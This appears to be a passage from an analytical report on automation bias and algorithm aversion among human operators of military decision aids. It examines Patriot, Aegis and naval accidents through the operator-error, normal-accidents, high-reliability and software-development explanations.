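Cadets also responded more to whether the adviser had finished testing. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had and 4.6% when it had not, according to the figures in the text. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to them. Among the young public, neither the testing nor the type of adviser had a statistically significant effect. The experiment may therefore have measured, in large part, willingness to take advice from anyone rather than a special trust in machines.

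Only the group a person belonged to predicted whether they would follow wrong AI advice. Knowledge and experience of AI, trust in it, practice score, age and sex had no significant effect once the researchers allowed for the group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they may have been more careful before they arrived. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after AI tools had become much more familiar.

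The cadets' attitudes fit the training explanation. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Yet the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and less likely to find it sinister. They doubted its accuracy, and that doubt should help someone catch a mistake.

### A little knowledge of AI

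The 702 young people came from a larger survey. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft exercise to about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into a score for AI background. The estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% for people with the lowest score, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

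This only partly supports their theory, because the curve counts every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Someone who switches more often relies more on the AI, but not necessarily too much. The curve's fall at the highest scores is also based on few people, since three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the cadets and young adults, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

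Other effects were in the expected direction but mostly small. Telling people that the adviser had finished testing raised switching by less than two percentage points, and mattered mainly to those who already trusted AI more than average. People who had got all five practice rounds wrong switched to the AI's answer over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This is partly sensible, because people who have just done badly have good reason to take advice.

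### The checklist and the wrong engine

The best-known experiment on automation bias, reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), took place in a flight simulator. During a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), 75% of the pilots using the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

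These percentages may come from very few crews. Two of the same researchers, Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe a simulation in which twelve airline crews used one of two electronic checklists or a paper one. If it was the same simulation, which seems likely, each group had about four crews, and the famous result was three crews against one. Suppose that four of the eight crews in the comparison would have shut down the wrong engine whichever checklist they used. There are 70 ways to choose those four, of which 16 put three in the electronic group and one puts all four there. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least this large, in this direction, with probability

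(16 + 1) ÷ 70 ≈ 0.24

or about one time in four. The result is a striking demonstration that professional pilots can make this error, but a poor estimate of how often they do.

Mary Cummings applied this research to military systems in a 2004 paper on decision aids used when time is short. She used the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of automation bias. The term fits the F/A-18 case reasonably well, if a crew member could have checked the object's speed by pressing a tab. It fits the Tornado case less well, because the Patriot crew was isolated and had little contradictory information to find.

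Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person does not look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which a person sees it and follows the machine anyway. They think an error made under an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias. By that standard, an analyst who has only seconds to approve each name on a list from Lavender may be part of a badly run process without being biased towards the machine.

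### What a good aid costs when it fails

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a larger experiment in which 80 students did several tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

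The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction for six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six unannounced events. The second row of this table follows by subtraction from Skitka's averages.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
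|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students better overall and much worse at the moments when it failed. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6.2 on the others. Whether this was a good bargain depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a mistake during one of the aid's failures did more than

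11.18 ÷ 6.19 ≈ 1.8

times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the students would have done better without the aid. In air defence, an ordinary mistake might be a late response to a routine contact, while following a wrong instruction could destroy a friendly aircraft.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds. People can apparently hand a task to a machine without thinking it especially reliable.

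### Why a more reliable aid can make its failures harder to catch

Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. One reason is that people get less practice at spotting mistakes when an aid rarely makes them. Suppose an operator receives 50 recommendations a day. If one in ten is wrong, the operator can find five mistakes a day and learn what they look like, but if only one in 10,000 is wrong, the first mistake will take an average of 200 days to appear.

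Checking also becomes harder to justify. If each check takes a minute, finding one mistake in 10,000 takes about 167 hours.

Researchers disagree about how much automation bias comes from people using a machine's output to avoid searching for information, and how much from overestimating what the machine can do, often because of its reputation or their own good experience with it. Jovchevski and colleagues note that a 2000 study by Skitka and others found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following their wrong instructions. That favours the effort-saving explanation, as do the students who underrated their aid and followed it anyway. The difference matters in practice because telling operators a system's error rate corrects a false belief but does not give them more time to check.

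### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berkeley Dietvorst and others on how people avoid or override an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms them. For example, someone who is right 80% of the time and ignores an aid that is right 90% of the time will make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions instead of 10.

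Distrusting a machine is a mistake only if it is more reliable than its users believe. Petrov had good reason to doubt the new Soviet satellite system, so his doubts were not algorithm aversion in this sense. The Vincennes is not a good example either, because Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example, writing that Aegis made this identification and the crew rejected it.

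The cadet study concludes that people rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, but the 44–45% it reports for such rejections is probably misleading. The paper says that it selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Yet 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice was

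236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9 ≈ 524

The paper analyses 516, or nearly all of them, so it seems to have counted people who were right from the start, and had nothing to change, as rejecting the AI's correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, so there were probably many such cases. The true rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower, and the similarity between the groups may not mean much.

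### What reduced the errors

Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, and only one clearly helped. Forty-eight students working alone and 48 pairs did the same task, and each student or pair again faced six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

| Remedy | Effect on following wrong instructions | Effect on missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching students about automation bias and how to avoid it | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six | None found |
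| Telling students they must check every instruction | 3.31 out of six, not a clear improvement | None found |
| Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction | None found | None found |
| Adding a second crew member | None found | None found |

The failure of the second crew member is worrying for any military that relies on a second person to monitor the screen. However, the experimenters had given the co-pilots 75 multiplication problems, so they were not free to watch it. A second person with no other task might have helped more.

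Teaching students about the bias had a more encouraging result, but those students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions and missed as many unannounced events as the others. A trained person can question an instruction, but noticing an event that the aid has not announced requires constant watching. The experiment tested students shortly after they had learned about the bias, so it does not show whether the benefit would last for months.

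The evidence is mixed on whether accountability stops people from trusting automation too much. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes the same pattern among students as well as commercial pilots. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case an organisation could not get the same result by threatening to punish mistakes. Wilkins, however, in a thesis on the subject, cites the 2000 study by Skitka and others as finding that accountability improved performance, and notes that there is little research.

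According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations work best when they make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools that would deliberately slow users down so that they reflect before accepting a recommendation. The idea is plausible for an analyst with plenty of time, but the results with Skitka's "Verify" label suggest that people can ignore a prompt as easily as a gauge.

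Professional experience does not reliably keep people from trusting machines too much. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which wrong advice from a computer made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were more likely to follow it. An earlier study, however, found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation did not flag. In a 2024 report on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that the interface contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

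### From a survey to a missile crew

The cadet study is a weak guide to how a Patriot crew would behave with one minute to decide, mainly because the cadets identified the aircraft themselves before they received any advice. Following the AI therefore meant abandoning an answer they had just given. A Patriot crew sees the computer's label as soon as the track appears, and may never form a separate opinion. The study probably overstates how well people would resist a machine's mistakes in a control shelter.

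The advice in the survey was also wrong about half the time, and there were only ten rounds, so participants could not develop the habits that come from months of using a machine that is nearly always right. The experiment with cadets did not test errors of omission, so it could not show whether they would miss an attack because the AI stayed silent.

The effect of fear is harder to predict. According to Horowitz and Kahn, research on algorithm aversion suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which might make a crew check more carefully. But the cadets faced no consequences for either kind of mistake, while a crew that wrongly ignores a missile warning may die. A crew could doubt the label and still fire because waiting seems more dangerous. This would look like automation bias, but the cause would be the crew's judgement about which mistake was worse.

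Skitka's older experiment resembles the crew's job more closely, even though its subjects were students. They were busy, the aid gave its instructions first and was usually right, and a gauge event lasted only ten seconds. Under those conditions they followed most of the wrong instructions, though no one had taught them to trust the aid. Hawley complained that the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust theirs, so the students' error rate may be closer than the cadets' to what he feared.

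A better test would use trained crews in a real control shelter, with a system that is right for weeks and then labels a friendly jet as a missile. It would also have to include real missiles, so that a crew could not score well by never firing.

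## Do the failures come from operators, organisations or design?

No single explanation fits every case. An operator usually made the last mistake, but earlier decisions about software, training and staffing had often made it likely. At Dhahran in 1991, the operators had no decision to make. Researchers and investigators have proposed four explanations, which lead to different predictions and remedies.

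| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator error, including automation bias | More careful people with the same equipment and information would have avoided the accident | Better training, selection and discipline |
| Normal accidents | Small faults combined in a way that nobody had foreseen | A simpler or slower system, or none at all |
| High-reliability organisations | The organisation practised too little, or its members did not challenge a mistake | Constant training, and authority for junior staff to stop an operation |
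| Software development | The hazard dates from the original design, in which users had little say | Involving users from the start and revising the software often |

### Careless operators

Blaming the crew makes some sense for the Vincennes, since two sailors on USS Sides recognised the airliner. The Vincennes's main computer had the right data, so the mistake was not mainly automation bias. Operator error cannot explain the Dhahran failure at all.

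The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 look like a clearer case of automation bias. According to Hawley, Major General Vane of the Army's air defence centre asked Army researchers to look into the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

The researchers traced the failures back to long before the war, when designers automated one function after another without working out which tasks were left for the operators or whether people could do them. The researchers called this "undisciplined automation". Over 25 years, each upgrade moved operators a little further from controlling Patriot by hand towards supervising it, while training and testing stayed much the same. In 2003 the crews largely did what the Army had taught them. Automation bias fairly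 describes their behaviour, but other soldiers with the same training would probably have behaved the same way.

Hawley also reviewed some 20 years of Army reports on how well people could operate Patriot. Evaluators had seen signs of many of the problems but had usually dismissed them as isolated training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. This finding is more convincing than his account of his own 1992 warning, because here he is criticising his own profession.

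### Faults that combine

The theory of normal accidents grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In *Accidents, Normal*, the American sociologist Charles Perrow describes two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not anticipate. Tight coupling means steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow puts military early warning in the same group.

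Complexity grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but 100 parts form

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

and adding one safety device to the 100 creates another 100 pairs. Most will never matter, but nobody can test them all in every condition. At Three Mile Island, four faults coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a new safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them separately. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are an unavoidable property of the system, even if they are very rare.

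The false alarm of November 1979 fits this theory fairly well. According to an official history cited in *Machine Failing*, a circuit at a ground station failed briefly just as the simulated attack entered the live system. The last block of real messages happened to be number 001 and the first block of test data was number 002, so the sequence would have looked unbroken. This account is uncertain because NORAD never reproduced the failure. NORAD had also asked earlier for a separate test computer, which shows that the general danger was foreseeable.

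Dhahran doesn't fit the idea of a normal accident well, because a single known fault was enough to cause the failure. The 2003 shootdowns look more like normal accidents because many things went wrong at once, and Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, uses them as an example. But Scharre also reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. False tracks of ballistic missiles may have been hard to predict when engineers designed the system, but soldiers in Kuwait had begun reporting them before the invasion, and so before a battery shot down the F/A-18.

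Perrow uses the term "normal accident" more strictly than many people who have borrowed it. He says neither the Chernobyl explosion nor the loss of the space shuttle Challenger was one, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. The two Patriot shootdowns probably do not qualify either. This strict definition makes the theory easier to test, but it also means the theory explains few accidents.

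### Organisations that seldom fail

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) asked why some dangerous operations hardly ever go wrong. They studied air traffic control, an electricity grid and flight operations on U.S. Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers were the most surprising case because their crews were young and turned over almost completely about every 40 months.

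The researchers thought this turnover helped. Nearly everyone on board was learning one job while teaching another, so people kept having to explain and re-examine their routines. Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission, and would not be in trouble for a false alarm. The researchers also followed a carrier whose preparation the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

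This theory would predict the Gettysburg's mistake in December 2024. The cruiser had rarely worked with the carrier group it was defending, and its crew did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. An official quoted by Military Times wished that the ships had practised together for longer than two days, because "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration". Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

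A carrier group can fail in this way despite carriers' reputation for reliability. *Organizing for Reliability* points out that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations, which did not necessarily represent the whole. A safe flight deck does not guarantee that the carrier and its escorts work well together.

The theory is also hard to refute. APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, describes how the submarine USS Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing vessel after two crew members failed to question their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. In its account, the submarine went from a high-reliability organisation to a low-reliability one within hours. If a good culture can disappear just before an accident, any accident can be explained as a lapse in culture. A fair test would have to rate organisations before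 anything went wrong. Perrow reports that Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces, and judged the high-reliability theory inadequate.

The flight-deck rule would be hard to copy in air defence because halting take-offs is usually safe, while holding fire is dangerous if a missile really is coming. A rule that let anyone on board stop a launch might have saved Flight 655, since one officer on the Vincennes suspected it was an airliner. In another battle, the same rule could lead to the loss of the ship.

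### Decisions made years earlier

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories give too little weight to what happens before the military receives its software. American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials set the requirements and contractors then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators mostly give feedback at the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hazards that developers miss because they don't know how people will use the system, and known hazards that are too expensive to fix.

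He tested the idea by process tracing, following the evidence step by step from a suspected cause to its effect. He used declassified documents, an archived forum on computer risks, and interviews with contractors and officials. Three of his four cases are accidents that other writers had blamed on complexity or poor training. He looked especially for evidence that only his theory would predict, such as a known fault that came from the development process and that more training could not have fixed.

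His most direct evidence concerns the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, told him of arguing in the mid-1970s for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe had used earlier systems in the Vietnam War. His managers refused, partly for good reasons, such as limited space on the display and doubts about the radar's precision. Jaffe said the Navy discussed the software requirements with the company in one meeting of a few hours. The indicator would have contradicted the false reports of a descent, though it might not have prevented them.

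Ding relies heavily on Hawley for the Patriot case, and Hawley blamed how the Army bought and developed the system. Hawley recalled an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

The third accident, in August 2017, involved steering rather than weapons. The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Touch screens had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the controls. When it later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

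Tiredness and poor training also contributed to the McCain collision, as high-reliability theory would predict. But the captain had got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of its automatic functions. High-reliability researchers usually count experienced people's freedom to work around procedures as a strength, but in this case it made an accident more likely.

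Ding's fourth case is a success. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, had developed a flight-planning tool through repeated trials with its users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the tool struggled with the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours. This is the weakest of the four cases, because the software scheduled transport aircraft rather than identifying targets. The evidence also comes from a single 17-day operation, as Ding notes, so it gives little indication of how often such software fails. Ding also acknowledges that constant revision may not suit nuclear command systems.

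The three accidents share a waterfall history, but so did most American military software. Suppose that 90% of systems came from that process and that it had no effect on safety. Three accidents chosen at random would still all involve it with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The shared history is therefore weak evidence. Jaffe's testimony is stronger because it links a specific design decision to information the crew later misjudged.

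The fleet-wide IFF fault on the Gettysburg, which is not among Ding's cases, also supports his argument. A Navy official speaking to TWZ described correcting such software as clearing "technical debt". USS Stark fits the argument badly, because its weapons were on standby and a control post was empty when the attack began, and better software development would not have filled that post.

A timely instruction to restart the batteries would have prevented the failure at Dhahran, so Ding overstates his case when he writes that a better Army organisation could not have prevented it.

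### Did the Navy's approach work better than the Army's?

Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They attribute the differences to the organisations rather than the weapons, concluding that the Army favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy favoured people's. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors helped identify each aircraft, and could do so by hand even when the system was in an automatic mode.

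Kahn and colleagues' comparison of Army and Navy guidance is useful but uneven. The Army justified its guidance by the speed of ballistic missiles, while the Navy passage they quote is about unidentified aircraft and comes from a manual 11 years older. They also acknowledge that the Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster.

The comparison was published in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg's crew relied too much on faulty equipment. In both Navy shootdowns, several people shared the work of identifying the aircraft and a captain decided to fire. According to the comparison, that arrangement resists automation bias. The death tolls do not show which service was safer, because nobody has published how many friendly or civilian aircraft flew within range of each system.

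The Army has tried to borrow the Navy's arrangement, having begun to accept that two people in a van were not enough to manage an air battle. Hawley describes a test of a new Patriot command post similar to the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser. Soldiers trained for the test in 2005 and 2006, but they still made too many simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. They had not reached their training targets, so the result does not show that the command post was a bad idea.

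### One shootdown, seven levels of control

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, McCarthy (2013) traced the loss of the Tornado from the two crews up to the headquarters running the war. McCarthy used a method developed by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who supervised the thesis, that treats safety as a matter of control. At each level, someone needs a goal, a way of acting, feedback, and an accurate understanding of what is happening below. Accidents tend to happen when that understanding is wrong. In this case, both crews believed that the IFF system would protect a friendly aircraft.

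| Level | What was missing | McCarthy's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | Any sign that their IFF had failed | A cockpit warning for every type of failure |
| Patriot battery | A second way to identify aircraft | Stricter conditions for operating alone |
| Patriot battalion | Instructions to narrow the missile criteria | Another way to send settings, and better training |
| RAF air wing | A check of every IFF mode | Checks before take-off and during the flight |
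| Land operations command | A full picture of the airspace for its batteries | Better communication with the air command |
| Air operations command | Landing procedures that allowed for Patriot positions | New procedures and safe corridors |
| Combined headquarters | Adequate rules for aircraft flying near batteries | Common rules, and independent checks of IFF codes |

Seen this way, one decision removed several safeguards at once. Commanders knowingly let the battery operate without its data link because the troops nearby needed protection from missiles. The link normally delivered the IFF codes, reports from other sensors and settings suited to the local threat. The battalion could still have sent new settings by voice through the neighbouring battery for the crew to enter by hand, but McCarthy found no sign that it did.

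McCarthy's thesis relies mainly on the published British and American reports, so its explanations of why the higher commands acted as they did are often guesses. It also lists failures at every level without estimating how much each mattered. Its diagram of who controlled whom leaves out Raytheon and the officials who bought Patriot, although the overly broad missile criteria were part of the system they supplied. Ding's complaint about starting too late applies here too.

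### What inquiries leave out

Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident tend to blame them, but never visit the places that had both and no accident. Suppose that 20 of the 62 Patriot units deployed in 2003 had lacked Mode 1 codes. An inquiry into the Tornado shootdown would find the codes missing, but 19 other units without codes would have shot down no friendly aircraft. To learn how much the codes mattered, investigators would have to compare units with and without them, but two shootdowns are too few for a reliable answer.

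High-reliability research has the opposite bias. Rochlin and colleagues studied organisations because they seldom failed, and did not compare them with accident-prone ones that might have trained just as hard.

Successful corrections are also easy to miss. The public knows about the battery that spared the second F/A-18 only because unnamed sources told a television reporter. Near misses in the chemical industry have been counted more fully. According to Perrow, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly in worse circumstances. No comparable count is public for air defence.

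Hindsight makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. Perrow describes safety inspectors who declared a chemical plant in West Virginia very safe, then called it an accident waiting to happen after it leaked. Patriot's test reports look damning now partly because readers know which of the recorded faults killed people. Evidence collected before an accident is therefore especially valuable. Three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, congressional auditors reported that Aegis crews could often work out the direction, timing and type of attack in their tests. The auditors had finished their interviews months before the shootdown, so hindsight is unlikely to explain their criticism of the tests.

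Ding argues that military officers who investigate accidents tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The 153-page American report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, although it does recommend changes to the equipment.

### Where the remedies conflict

Punishing individuals can discourage the openness that high-reliability organisations depend on, because sailors who fear for their careers may keep quiet about a fault. McCarthy repeats Leveson's principle that "blame is the enemy of safety". But leaving people in their jobs can also damage morale. According to Military Times, airmen's accounts of the Gettysburg incident reached social media because the crews were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be trying to prevent a repeat.

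Theorists also disagree about who should decide. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires local judgement, because only the people nearest a fault may understand it. He doubts that an organisation can have both. High-reliability researchers think it can, by shifting authority as circumstances change. Patriot crews have faced this problem under both local and central control, first in the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado and later under the rule that every shot needed Air Force approval.

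McCarthy's remedy for the Tornado is mostly to add checks. Perrow warns in *Normal Accidents* that precautions add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, and Sagan argued the same about nuclear warning systems. Having another unit test an aircraft's IFF after take-off is probably worth the added complexity, because that check uses a separate source of information.

Frequent software updates, which Ding recommends, can undermine the practice crews need. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new Patriot software tested after 2005 than the existing standard provided. Updates can also introduce faults, as the partial repair of Patriot's clock conversion may have done before Dhahran.

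Perrow's most radical suggestion, in his Montreal Review retrospective *Normal Accidents*, is that a complex, tightly coupled system capable of catastrophe perhaps should not exist. But giving up Patriot would have left soldiers in Kuwait exposed to missiles that it intercepted. Loosening the coupling is often more practical, as in the Soviet procedure of waiting for nuclear explosions before firing.
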